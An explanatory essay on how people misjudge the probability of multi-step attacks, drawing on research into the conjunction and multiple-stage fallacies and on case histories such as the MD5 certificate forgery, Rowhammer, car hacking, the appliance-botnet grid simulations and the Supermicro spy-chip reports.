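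Anchoring on individual probabilities can make a chain of likely steps seem more dangerous than it is. It can also make a network with a hundred unlikely ways in seem safer than it is, because nobody adds up the small chances. Tversky and Kahneman draw a similar contrast between a plan, which needs every step to go right, and a nuclear reactor, which can malfunction if any one essential component fails.

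Attack steps usually aren't independent, whereas Bar-Hillel's marble draws were independent by design. An intuitive estimate above the product of the steps' probabilities can therefore be correct. For example, a guess of 54% for the five-step attack is too high if the steps are independent, but exactly right if half of the attackers are experts.

Two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone, however strongly they are correlated. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman named Linda to 142 students. Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. 85% of the students judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller". It can't be more probable,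 because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

In another group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely when the alternative read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The researchers added those words in case students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Training made the mistake less common, but 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it on a version of the original question.

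The test closest to threat analysis took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, averaging 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations, averaging 0.47%. Adding the invasion could only make the forecast less likely, but it more than tripled the average estimate because it supplied a reason for the break.

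A causal link seems to mislead people when they judge the chance of two things together. 58% of students thought a man in a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the man over 55 was a different, unrelated person. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people more naturally think of the chance of an effect given its cause than the chance of both, which raises their estimate. An analyst judging how likely a thief is to get into the shop and empty the safe may likewise picture a thief already at the safe.

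Judgments about attack chains are especially prone to this error because the chains are made of causal links. Each convincing detail makes the story more believable, but it can only lower the probability that events will follow that exact story. Tversky and Kahneman accept scenarios as a way to show that an outcome is feasible, but object to using them as the main way to judge how probable it is. That is a fair rule for composition arguments too.

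### The multiple-stage fallacy

One way to avoid overestimating the likelihood of a whole attack is to list its steps and multiply their probabilities, though this can make the estimate too low. Some well-known estimates use this method, including the political scientist John Mueller's twenty-step argument that nuclear terrorism is unlikely and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI.

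*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how a writer can arrive at a very small probability by listing the stages that must come before an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them. Yudkowsky's main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, and 0.5^6 is 1.6%. By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of winning the nomination.

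Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people multiply unconditional probabilities where the chain rule requires conditional ones. Silver was probably imagining the Trump of August 2015 in the later contests, rather than a candidate who had already won several. Even people who know the rule can make this mistake, because it is hard to imagine how far an unexpected run of success would change one's mind. An analyst who thinks of the average attacker at every step of the five-step attack makes the same mistake, and will answer 33% when the mixture of experts and novices makes it 54%.

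Writers may also list stages that turn out to be optional. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference website, notes that Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, never happened because Trump arrived with enough delegates. A tree would have shown the fight as a branch needed only if he had too few.

People also avoid extreme probabilities, which can make a long attack chain look less likely than it is. Suppose an attack has ten steps and each is 95% likely given the ones before it. The whole attack then has a 60% chance. An analyst who thinks it rash to go above 80% for any step will calculate 11%, even though each estimate felt cautious. A sceptic could lower the figure further by splitting the same attack into more steps and capping each at 80%.

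The Trump example is weaker support for this than it first appears. One nomination can't refute a 2% forecast, and Yudkowsky allows that a low figure might not have been crazy at the time. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence. But people betting in March knew more than that Trump had passed four stages. They also knew by how much he had won and which rivals were left. Some of the gap comes from that extra information rather than from Silver's method.

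Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the stages gives the correct answer if those probabilities are correct, however many stages there are, because the chain rule is a mathematical identity. Errors come from the probability estimates and the choice of stages. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far in recommending against this method altogether.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defends his own estimate of the odds that cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will succeed. The estimate used about thirty steps, and Yudkowsky had called the result an "absolutely ridiculous" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that his figures were conditional from the start, that there was only one serious route to revival, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He concedes that conditioning on a run of successes is very hard. His first version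 also included so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman defends the method by arguing that listing steps makes people think through a plan they would otherwise judge too hopefully. Businesses use it to predict how many potential customers will buy, and Kaufman thinks they do much better this way than by guessing the total. According to a comment quoted below Yudkowsky's post, the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used it all the time. This evidence is anecdotal, though reasonable. But businesses can measure their conditional probabilities by counting how many customers reached each stage and how many went on, whereas an analyst of an untried attack mostly has to imagine them.

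Long lists of alternatives can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose an attacker has ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is just under 10%, but an analyst reluctant to put any route below 5% will arrive at about 40%. Few people who argue from such lists do the calculation. They say there are many ways in and leave readers to assume that one must work, without asking how many of the routes depend on the same bottleneck.

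### The step nobody listed

All of these estimates assume that the list of steps is complete. Suppose everyone has overlooked a sixth step, and attackers have only a one in ten chance of getting past it, even with repeated tries. The 33% for independent steps becomes 3.3%, the 54% for mixed attackers becomes 5.4%, and the 96% for three free tries becomes 9.6%. With two routes, the 55% falls to 5.5% if both need the extra step, but only to 35% if one avoids it. Better estimates for the five known steps would not reveal the mistake.

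People are poor at noticing such gaps. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) presented the reasons a car might not start as a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail. Its branches included the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged under each branch. Some saw a version without three of the branches, and should have moved the failures from those branches to "all other problems".

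Students who saw the full tree put about 8 failures in 100 under that heading. Those with the shortened tree should therefore have put about 47 there, but they put 14. Garage mechanics did better but still added only about half as many as they should have. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, later tested several explanations and attributed most of the effect to availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a branch missing from the page is less likely to come to mind.

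The effect of a missing branch depends on whose failures the tree lists. A company usually lists the ways its defences could fail, so a missing branch makes the company look safer than it is. If an analyst instead lists everything that could go wrong for the attacker, a missing branch is an overlooked requirement and makes the attack look easier than it is. Few composition arguments include this second kind of tree, and readers who aren't shown one probably won't think of its branches themselves.

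Drawing the tree in great detail once again tempts the sceptic to list more stages. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch more weight when they saw it split into two. A sceptic who lists "the guard comes back early", "the guard hears the door" and "the guard has brought a dog" will make the burglary look harder than one who writes only "the guard".

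## Which attacks dismissed as theoretical were later carried out?

A sceptic who rejects a composition argument can usually point to something missing, such as a step nobody has managed or a condition real targets don't meet. For the MD5 hash function, Rowhammer memory errors, a one-byte mistake in Linux and the computers in cars, somebody later supplied the missing part. These cases show which objections later failed and why, but not how often sceptics are wrong, because people remember the warnings that came true better than the ones that didn't.

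### MD5, 2004 to 2012

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. MD5, which Ron Rivest designed in 1991, produces a 128-bit fingerprint. A digital signature covers the fingerprint rather than the file, so a signature on one file is also valid for any other file with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers call two such files a collision.

Web browsers rely on signatures to tell a real bank's website from a fake. Companies called certification authorities sign certificates that confirm who runs a site, and a browser accepts any certificate signed by an authority on its list. A forger who got an authority to sign a harmless certificate could copy the signature onto a harmful one if both had the same fingerprint.

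In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu presented the first MD5 collision. The two colliding files could differ only in blocks of random-looking data, which seemed useless to a forger. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens write that for this reason "no convincing threatening scenarios arose".

Researchers then removed the obstacles one by one. In 2005, Wang and two colleagues made a pair of colliding certificates, but both named the same owner, so an impostor would have gained little. In 2007, Marc Stevens found a way to make files collide even if they began differently, which allowed certificates with different owners. A forger still had to predict the serial number and dates the authority would put on the certificate. Experts thought this would require considerable control over the authority's procedures.

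*MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) describes how the team overcame this last obstacle. They collected about 30,000 certificates that browsers trusted and found that 9,000 still relied on MD5, four years after the first collision. RapidSSL had issued 97% of those 9,000, and its automated system was regular enough for the team to predict a new certificate's serial number and validity dates. They failed on three weekends, sometimes because another customer's order arrived at the wrong moment, and succeeded on the fourth. The forged certificate made them a certification authority that all common browsers trusted, so they could issue trusted certificates for any website. They had spent $657 on certificates and borrowed a university's cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.

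The objection about serial numbers was correct for many authorities, which already used random ones. But browsers trusted every authority on the list equally, so the attack needed only one that didn't use random serial numbers.

Sotirov and colleagues did not demonstrate a theft from a bank customer end to end. A thief would also have to divert the customer to a false website, which they suggested could be done through a separate flaw in the internet's address system that Dan Kaminsky had found earlier in 2008. They also gave their certificate an expiry date in 2004, so that browsers would reject it if anyone stole it. The argument for the whole theft was therefore still a composition argument, but the team had demonstrated the step that people had doubted.

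RapidSSL's owner, Verisign, stopped using MD5 for these certificates at once. Microsoft barred outside certificate authorities from using MD5 from January 2009, but overlooked its own use of it in a licensing service. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, attackers apparently used that service to forge a certificate in February 2010. The forged certificate let Flame, a spying program with targets mostly in the Middle East, pose as a genuine Windows update and spread between computers. Flame's discovery became public only in May 2012.

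The first known malicious use of an MD5 collision came about six years after the first collision, and the public learned of it two years later. In between, a sceptic who said that nobody had ever used one in a real attack would have been wrong but would have had no way of knowing it.

Flame's makers did not use the method that Stevens and colleagues had published. CWI initially credited them with "world-class cryptanalysis", but Fillinger and Stevens later reconstructed much of the work and concluded that it took real expertise, though parts of it were less efficient than the published method. They estimate that each collision took roughly 40,000 core-hours, or three days on about 560 cores, which some university groups could afford. They also note that on Windows Vista and earlier versions, an ordinary certificate from the licensing service would have worked without a collision, so the most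 difficult step in the chain was necessary only against newer versions.

### Rowhammer, 2014 to 2026

A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. In 2014, Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues reported that if a program accesses one row rapidly enough, charge can leak from the row next to it and change the bits there. This effect, known as Rowhammer, meant that a program could alter data it had no permission to touch.

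Attackers seemed to lack a way to control the result, because a few stray memory errors are more likely to crash a computer than to let an intruder take it over. In March 2015, less than a year after the first report, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, used such errors to turn an ordinary program's limited rights into full control of a Linux machine. The memory chips they used were already on sale. Dullien recalls in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* that much of the security and computer science community had been convinced that attackers could not make meaningful use of such errors. He is not a neutral witness, since he helped prove them wrong, but the attack itself is not in dispute.

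Manufacturers responded with a defence built into the memory, which refreshes rows that seem to be under attack. *GPUHammer* (2025) lists several later attacks that got past it, including one that worked on some DDR5 chips. The underlying problem has also got worse, because the number of accesses needed to cause an error in computers' main memory has fallen over time.

Until 2025, nobody had publicly shown the effect in the memory of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems. According to *GPUHammer*, nobody had studied the question because there were no openly available tools for testing such memory. The lack of a demonstration was therefore weak evidence that the chips were safe. Researchers then built the tools, and *GPUHammer* reported errors in July 2025. *GPUBreach* (2026) used errors in Nvidia graphics memory to take control of the main computer, even with a standard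 protection switched on.

Error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs stray changes, still seemed to be an effective defence. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) says Nvidia had spent a year telling people it was the answer. In August 2026, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that an attack called GPUThor had defeated error correction on Nvidia workstation cards and, on one model, taken full control of the host computer. This was thirteen months after the first reported errors in graphics memory.

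*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) reports gaps between the accepted physical explanations of read disturbance and the errors that real chips produce, so it would be rash to treat any current defence as final.

All of these results come from laboratories. In October 2026, Antipov reported in *Безопасность за чужой счёт* ("Security at someone else's expense") that AMD had slowed down DDR5 memory to protect against a hypothetical attack, and that ordinary users had already felt the effects of the fix although there had been no real incidents so far. Sceptics who thought Rowhammer could never give an attacker control were wrong within a year, but those who thought criminals wouldn't bother with it have a much better record, presumably because criminals have easier ways in.

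### The poisoned NUL byte, 2014

Many programs mark the end of a piece of text with a NUL byte, a byte whose bits are all zero. In 1998, Olaf Kirch showed that an attacker could take control of a program that wrote a single NUL byte just outside its proper place. Evans (2014), a member of Project Zero, recalls that people were "surprised and horrified" that such a minor error could have this effect.

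Sixteen years later, Evans's colleague Tavis Ormandy found a similar error in glibc, a library most Linux programs use. The error affected a different area of memory, where glibc had extra checks against this kind of damage, and many people doubted that an attacker could use it. Project Zero tested this with a war game. One member wrote a small practice program containing the error, and the team took control of it.

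Evans then tried attacking a real program that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. This was far harder than attacking the practice program, but Evans got from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine within weeks of Ormandy's disclosure.

Evans ran the test under favourable conditions, starting with an account on the machine and choosing the 32-bit edition of Fedora because it promised to be easier. An outsider would have needed another way in. On Ubuntu, another version of Linux, the length of a folder name happened to make the error harmless in the same program, although Evans had not explored every way around this. The sceptics may therefore have been right about Ubuntu, even though they were wrong about the error in general.

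The finished attack failed about one time in eight. It took only a few seconds and an attacker could run it again, so if the attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed more than 98% of the time.

Evans wrote the account to discourage arguments about whether a given flaw is exploitable, citing a long history of "proclamations of non-exploitability that end up being neither advisable nor correct". Evans thinks the time would be better spent releasing the fix. This is good advice for a one-byte mistake, which is easy to correct and can easily take longer to argue about. It is less convincing when the precaution has a significant drawback. AMD's customers have slower memory because of a precaution against an attack that may never reach them, and they could reasonably ask how likely it is.

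Building the attack also led Evans to several other weaknesses that a debate would not have revealed, including a memory leak that had seemed harmless. Evans recommended fixing them too.

### Cars, 2010 to 2015

A modern car contains dozens of computers that exchange messages over a shared network. In 2010, Karl Koscher and colleagues at two American universities connected a laptop to that network in a test car and showed that they could disable the brakes or stop the engine whatever the driver did. The obvious objection was that they needed to get inside the car first, and anyone who can do that can also cut the brake lines.

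The same research group answered this objection in 2011, when Stephen Checkoway and colleagues took over a car remotely, including through its built-in mobile phone connection. They did not name the manufacturer, which may be partly why the objection persisted. When Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek controlled a Ford and a Toyota from a laptop in 2013, again with a cable, Toyota replied that it was concerned with wireless attacks from outside the vehicle.

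In July 2015, Miller and Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away over the mobile network while a journalist who had agreed to the test drove it on a motorway. They cut power from the engine to the wheels, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The company said it knew of no such attack outside the demonstration.

The 2015 test came five years after the first laboratory result, although the technical gap had closed after one year. It added a named car model that people owned, a driver on a public road and a film of the result. A manufacturer can easily treat an attack on an unnamed test car as another company's problem.

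### Why small flaws add up

Dullien has a theory about why experts so often misjudge flaws like these. A developer imagines an abstract machine with a limited set of permitted states. The program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer, which can be in vastly more states than the developer planned for. A flaw lets an attacker push the computer into one of the unplanned states, which Dullien calls weird states.

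The program usually keeps running after that, applying its normal operations to a situation nobody designed them for. Each new input from the attacker triggers another operation, so the inputs in effect become instructions for a new computer that the developer never meant to build. Dullien calls this computer a "weird machine". *What are Weird Machines?*, a page from Dartmouth College, connects the term to earlier conference talks. An exploit is a program that runs on the weird machine and breaks one of the original design's security rules.

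Similarly, suppose the jeweller's cleaner puts anything left in the corridor out with the rubbish, and the rubbish goes into an unlocked yard. Both routines are harmless until somebody gets the cash box into the corridor. The staff will then move it to the yard as part of their normal work, and the thief can collect it there.

On this account, a very small flaw can be enough, because it only has to start the attack and the target's own code carries out the rest. A larger program gives the attacker more operations to use. Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, describes this as a change in how people understand the root cause of such attacks, from a programmer's mistake to a property of the whole system.

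The theory also helps explain why software steps are easier to join than the steps of a burglary. A copied key opens one door, whereas a successful exploit often lets the attacker run any code they like within one part of the system, and they can write that code to suit the next step. Joining the steps is still not automatic, as GitHub's phone chain showed.

Dullien illustrates the theory with a toy program that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with its own password. A user who enters the right password gets the secret back. An attacker should be able to do no better than guess, and as there are about 2^32 possible passwords, the chance of success after n guesses should be no more than

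n / 2^32.

Dullien then allows the attacker to change one bit of the program's stored data at any moment they choose. Two versions of the program do the same job but organise their data differently. Changing one bit is enough to steal a secret from the version with the more efficient layout. For the version that keeps everything in a plain list, Dullien proves that the change helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra guesses would, which raises the chance of success by roughly one in 430,000.

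Nobody could have told these versions apart by watching them in normal use, and a failed attack on the efficient version would not have shown that it was safe. Dullien writes that a vulnerability provides "an assembly language for a computer that has never been programmed before", and the attacker has to work out by experiment what each instruction does. If an expert fails after a week, there may be no exploit, or the expert may not yet understand the instructions well enough to find one. To rule out an exploit, someone would have to consider every weird state the flaw can produce and everything that could follow from each.

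Failure to find an exploit is still some evidence that none exists, and Dullien's proof shows that safety can be proved for a simple enough design. But real programs are rarely that simple. Dullien also gives examples of flaws that experts wrongly dismissed, including Rowhammer and flaws in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache. These were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how many flaws experts correctly dismissed.

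### From a proof of concept to a dependable attack

A proof of concept is a first draft of an exploit. GitHub describes "a world of difference" between a first effort and a tool that can compromise real people. Its own phone exploit chain, which takes three long articles to explain, gives some idea of the work involved. The researcher started from the attacker's final goal, control of the core of the phone's operating system, and worked back towards the web page a victim would visit. Each of the three flaws needed its own exploit, and each exploit had to get past defences designed to stop it.

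Criminals and spies need exploits that work on many kinds of phone, because they can't choose which phone the victim owns. On 3 March 2026, Google and the security company iVerify disclosed a finished kit called Coruna. It contains 23 exploits arranged in five complete chains, which together cover iPhone software from version 13.0 to 17.2.1. The kit identifies the victim's model and software version and selects the exploits that fit. The victim only has to load a web page. The kit's developers had documented the code in detail and updated one exploit, seen in an earlier spying campaign, to work on newer Apple chips.

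The kit spread beyond its first known users. In February 2025, Google captured parts of it being used by a customer of a commercial surveillance company. By the middle of the year, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on hacked Ukrainian websites. By late 2025, criminals based in China had placed it on a large network of fake financial websites, where it infected iPhones and searched them for access to cryptocurrency. iVerify estimates that this campaign compromised at least 42,000 phones. Nobody has publicly established how the kit passed from one group to the next.

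In October 2025, Apple was still attributing all the system-level attacks it saw on iPhones to mercenary spyware. That fairly summarized the attacks then publicly known, but it was out of date within months at most. The high cost of building a chain had stopped criminals only as long as they had to build it themselves. The Chinese group needed a copy of the kit, some fake websites and code for emptying cryptocurrency wallets, all of which were far easier to get than five working chains.

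The kit was much less effective by then. It did not work against the latest iPhone software, and in January 2024 Apple had fixed a flaw that the kit's newest chain relied on. It also stopped running if the phone was in Lockdown Mode, Apple's setting for people at high risk of attack. A chain like this is still useful to thieves, who can wait for anyone with an outdated phone, but it is of little use to a spy whose target installs every update.

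### Why these gaps closed

In most of these cases, the attackers could fail and try again. Each certificate request cost Stevens's team as little as $2.25, and RapidSSL had no check for unusual patterns of orders, so three failed weekends did not expose them. Evans could repeat an attack every few seconds. Miller and Valasek could practise on their own Jeep before anyone drove it on a motorway.

Software can also be copied exactly, so an exploit that one team gets working can become available to everyone, whether the team publishes it, as Stevens and colleagues did with their code in June 2009, or loses control of it. For the copies to work widely, the targets have to be alike. Fiat Chrysler had to recall 1.4 million vehicles because they shared the same weakness, whereas Rowhammer depends on physical differences between individual memory chips, so an attack that works on one may fail on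 the one next to it.

Many people were looking for these attacks, and most published what they found. Several groups worked on the MD5 forgery for four years, each building on the others' results. People thought graphics memory was safe while nobody had the tools to test it, but that changed about a year after someone got them. AI systems that can carry out intrusions themselves will presumably add to the number of searchers.

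Finally, the attackers could choose their targets. Many of the sceptics' objections were true of a typical certification authority, Linux computer or iPhone, but the attackers looked for an atypical one. Whether this matters to a particular defender depends on how the systems are connected. Evans's success on Fedora left Ubuntu users no worse off. But a bank that had bought its certificate from the most careful authority was still exposed to a forgery from RapidSSL, because its customers' browsers trusted both authorities.

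## Which plausible attack chains failed or were never shown?

Sceptics were wrong about MD5 and Rowhammer, but other attack chains that sounded just as plausible have never been publicly shown to work. A simulated blackout caused by household appliances became much less severe when a second team added the grid's own protections to the simulation. Researchers could not reproduce a reported computer infection called badBIOS, and reports of spy chips in Supermicro servers never produced a chip that outsiders could examine. A warning about the Boeing 787 was never settled, because the researcher had no aircraft to test it on and Boeing would not publish its own tests.

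### Household appliances and the power grid

A botnet is a group of hijacked devices under one attacker's control. One of the best known, Mirai, took over about 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices, and its operators used them to overwhelm other computers with traffic. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) considered what an attacker could do with hijacked air conditioners and water heaters, which use far more electricity than the devices in Mirai.

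Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment. If many appliances switch on at once, the generators slow down, and if they slow too far they disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Transmission lines can also overload. When one shuts down, its current moves to other lines, which may then overload.

Soltan and colleagues simulated both effects. In a small model of the grid in western North America, every generator disconnected. In a model of the Polish grid in summer 2008, a much smaller rise in demand shut down 263 lines and cut off 86% of the load.

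A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) repeated the attack in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, using a model that included the grid's protection equipment.

| | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Already controls the appliances | Already controls the appliances, spread evenly across the grid |
| Grid | Publicly available models | A real North American regional grid, unnamed |
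| Emergency cuts to some customers | Not fully considered | Included |
| Overloaded lines | Fail at once | Fail after a delay that depends on the overload |
| Worst result | Blackout of most or all of the grid | Some customers lose power, and the grid splits into separate parts |

The emergency cuts matter most. When the generators slow past a set point, automatic equipment disconnects selected groups of customers, but not hospitals, bringing demand back towards supply before the generators drop out. The delay on overloaded lines also helps, because operators can keep using those lines for a while in an emergency. With both protections in the model, the original attacks caused no blackout, and neither did the stronger versions that Huang and colleagues then devised.

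Huang and colleagues were also surprised that so small a rise in demand could bring down the Polish model. Grid operators must normally be able to keep the grid running after losing any single component. Texas, for example, keeps enough power in reserve to replace two nuclear units that fail together, far more than would be needed for a rise on that scale. Huang and colleagues suspect that the Polish model did not meet the single-component standard even before the attack began. The original results also suggest this, because a 2004 version of the Polish grid withstood attacks that crippled the 2008 version.

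Some damage remained possible. The emergency cuts leave some customers without electricity to protect everyone else. In the most severe simulations, the grid split into three or more islands, each of which kept running but was more vulnerable to the next failure. But Huang and colleagues found it very hard to produce a collapse of the whole system, which can take days to restart.

Soltan and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They concede that they had not fully considered existing controls, and that their analysis of cascading failures "may only reflect the worst case scenario". They add that some air conditioners reach full power too slowly to cause a sudden jump in demand, and that the hijacked appliances would all have to be on the same grid, whereas an ordinary botnet can use devices from anywhere. Neither team tested whether an attacker could hijack enough appliances in one region.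 Mirai shows that someone can hijack a great many devices, but those were not high-wattage appliances and did not have to be in one place.

The rebuttal has weaknesses too. Huang and colleagues assume that the protections work, though they acknowledge that some real blackouts began when a badly configured device failed to act. Their agreement with the grid's operator prevents them from naming the grid or publishing its layout, so other researchers can't rerun the simulation on the same system. They also didn't study attacks concentrated in one area, which they left for later work.

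Cardenas, one of the three critics, returned to the question in *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022). The paper confirmed that the basic attack rarely succeeds, but found in simulations that an attacker who knows more about the grid would do significantly better. The 2019 result therefore still holds for the attack it covered, but it doesn't show that every attack of this type would fail.

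Later assessments differ in tone more than in evidence. Route Fifty (2019) reported that an official at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory considered such attacks unlikely but thought they could become more likely. *Graph-based Impact Analysis of Cyber-Attacks on Behind-the-Meter Infrastructure* (2025) simulated a related attack on a local grid and found no violation of voltage, line or transformer limits, but calls for repeating the work on models of real networks. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) still ranks attacks through appliances among the most consequential threats to modern grids. It describes their feasibility as "first demonstrated conceptually", which is generous for a simulation that starts with the botnet already in place.

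Attackers have caused blackouts by another route. In December 2015, intruders got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers, and a second attack a year later left part of Kyiv without power for over an hour. Anyone who doubts the appliance attack can still take blackouts seriously. An attacker who wants to cause one also has less reason to take control of a huge number of water heaters when another method has already worked.

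### badBIOS

Ars Technica's *Meet “badBIOS,” the mysterious Mac and PC malware that jumps airgaps* (2013) reports that three years earlier, security consultant Dragos Ruiu had installed a fresh operating system on a laptop and seen the laptop change its own firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer. The laptop then would not start from a CD. Over the following years, Ruiu came to believe that a single infection had spread through his laboratory to computers running Windows, Linux and BSD. He thought it arrived on USB sticks, and that infected machines could exchange data by ultrasonic sound even without a network connection.

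People took the claims seriously partly because Ruiu was making them. On the day the story appeared, McRee (2013) reminded readers in *Happy Halloween* that Ruiu organised two well-known security conferences. Technology.ie called the claims plausible and Ruiu well respected.

Each feature was plausible on its own. Firmware can be rewritten, USB sticks can carry infections, and a speaker can send data to a microphone. But Ruiu's claim required one program to do all of this on several kinds of computer and to survive repeated attempts to remove it. Each added feature made the account less probable even as it made it more vivid, as with Linda the feminist bank teller.

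Ruiu gave other researchers forensic data from his machines, and within a week some said publicly that they could not reproduce his findings. Ars Technica's follow-up, reposted as *Researcher skepticism grows over badBIOS malware claims* (l33tdawg, 2013), quotes Arrigo Triulzi, who had examined the data: "either I am not as good as people say or there is really nothing".

Triulzi was right to leave both possibilities open. Ruiu believed that the infection covered its tracks, so an examiner who found nothing might have been looking at a clean machine or at one with a well-hidden infection. Because Ruiu's claim fits either result, a failed search doesn't support it. Computers also misbehave for ordinary reasons, and a laptop that won't start from a CD may just have a faulty drive. The case lacked an infected machine that behaved as Ruiu described while somebody else was watching.

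### Spy chips in Supermicro servers

On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had secretly added chips to circuit boards made for Supermicro, a large American server supplier. Krebs (2018) describes the alleged chip as about the size of a grain of rice. According to *Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware* (2018), the magazine relied on 17 anonymous sources and said the operation had reached 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon.

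Bloomberg reported that someone had carried out the attack, whereas the appliance botnet claim was only that someone could. Security experts found it plausible that a factory could add a chip to a board and that a chip could open a way into a server. But believing that this had actually happened meant trusting Bloomberg's sources.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report and asked Bloomberg to retract it. American and British security agencies also disputed it. Gruber (2018) quotes Amazon's statement that it never found modified hardware or malicious chips in servers in any of its data centres. He concluded that either Bloomberg was significantly wrong about Apple and Amazon or the two companies had issued blatantly false denials. In December, Supermicro announced that an audit had found nothing malicious (Fleishman, 2018, *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components,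 Countering Report*).

Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, called the attack plausible but thought it wasn't real. If someone had put chips on boards in large numbers, he argued, "we would have seen a photo of the alleged chip already". He also thought spies had easier and less obvious ways to get into such equipment.

In February 2021, Bloomberg published *The Long Hack*, which had more sources than its 2018 story but still didn't produce a chip. It presented the 2018 story as part of a longer history in which American officials had spent years investigating China's use of Supermicro products. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, quotes the article's central claim, which rests on 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials. Five of them said the FBI had opened a counterintelligence investigation around 2012 and monitored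 a small group of Supermicro workers. Schneier, who had rejected the first story, wrote that the attack had "been going on since at least 2008" and recommended the article.

The security researcher Matt Tait, quoted in Fortune (2021), objected to "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" and told Bloomberg to publish documents if it had any. The number of sources matters less than where each of them got the information. If ten former officials heard about the chip at the same briefing, and the briefing was wrong, all ten will be wrong. Counting them as ten independent sources is the same mistake as treating the steps of an attack as independent when they aren't.

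The sources who gave their names did not supply the missing evidence. Jay Tabb, a former FBI official, spoke about the general danger but declined to discuss the FBI's investigation. Data Center Dynamics quotes a man who said the chip "was architected onto the final device" but would not say which company he worked for at the time. Confirmation of an investigation would show only that officials suspected something, and Fortune notes that the investigation's outcome is unclear.

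Supermicro (2021) called the new article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". The company also told Bloomberg that neither the government nor any customer had ever contacted it about the alleged investigations. The National Security Agency stood by its earlier comments and said it could not confirm the incident. Bloomberg maintained that its first report had been incomplete, not wrong. *The Long Hack* (Tsai, 2021) describes what that report covered as "only part of a larger chain of events".

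Both sides could be partly right. The FBI may have investigated Supermicro's supply chain for good reasons while the story about Apple and Amazon was false. A reader can't tell, because no outsider has been able to examine a board or document, or question a first-hand witness.

### The Boeing 787

A Boeing 787 has three electronic networks, as The Register's *WTF is Boeing on?* (2019) explains. One runs the in-flight entertainment, one serves the crew and maintenance staff, and one connects the avionics that fly the aircraft, but they are not physically separate. In 2008 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposed special conditions on the 787 because it thought the design might let passengers' connections reach systems that matter for safety.

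In September 2018, Ruben Santamarta of the security firm IOActive found some of the software for the Boeing 787's crew and maintenance network on a Boeing server that anyone could reach through a Google search. IOActive's *Arm IDA and Cross Check Reversing the 787s Core Network* (2019) reports several flaws in this software and describes what it calls the first plausible and detailed public attack paths to an airliner's avionics. An intruder might start in the entertainment network, use the flaws to take over part of the crew network, and move from there toward the avionics.

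Santamarta had studied the software but had never run an attack on a 787 or in one of Boeing's laboratories. He said at the time that he had confirmed the flaws but had not confirmed that anyone could exploit them. Schneier (2019), in *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787*, quotes a longer statement in which Santamarta said he was not claiming to be able to bring down an aircraft.

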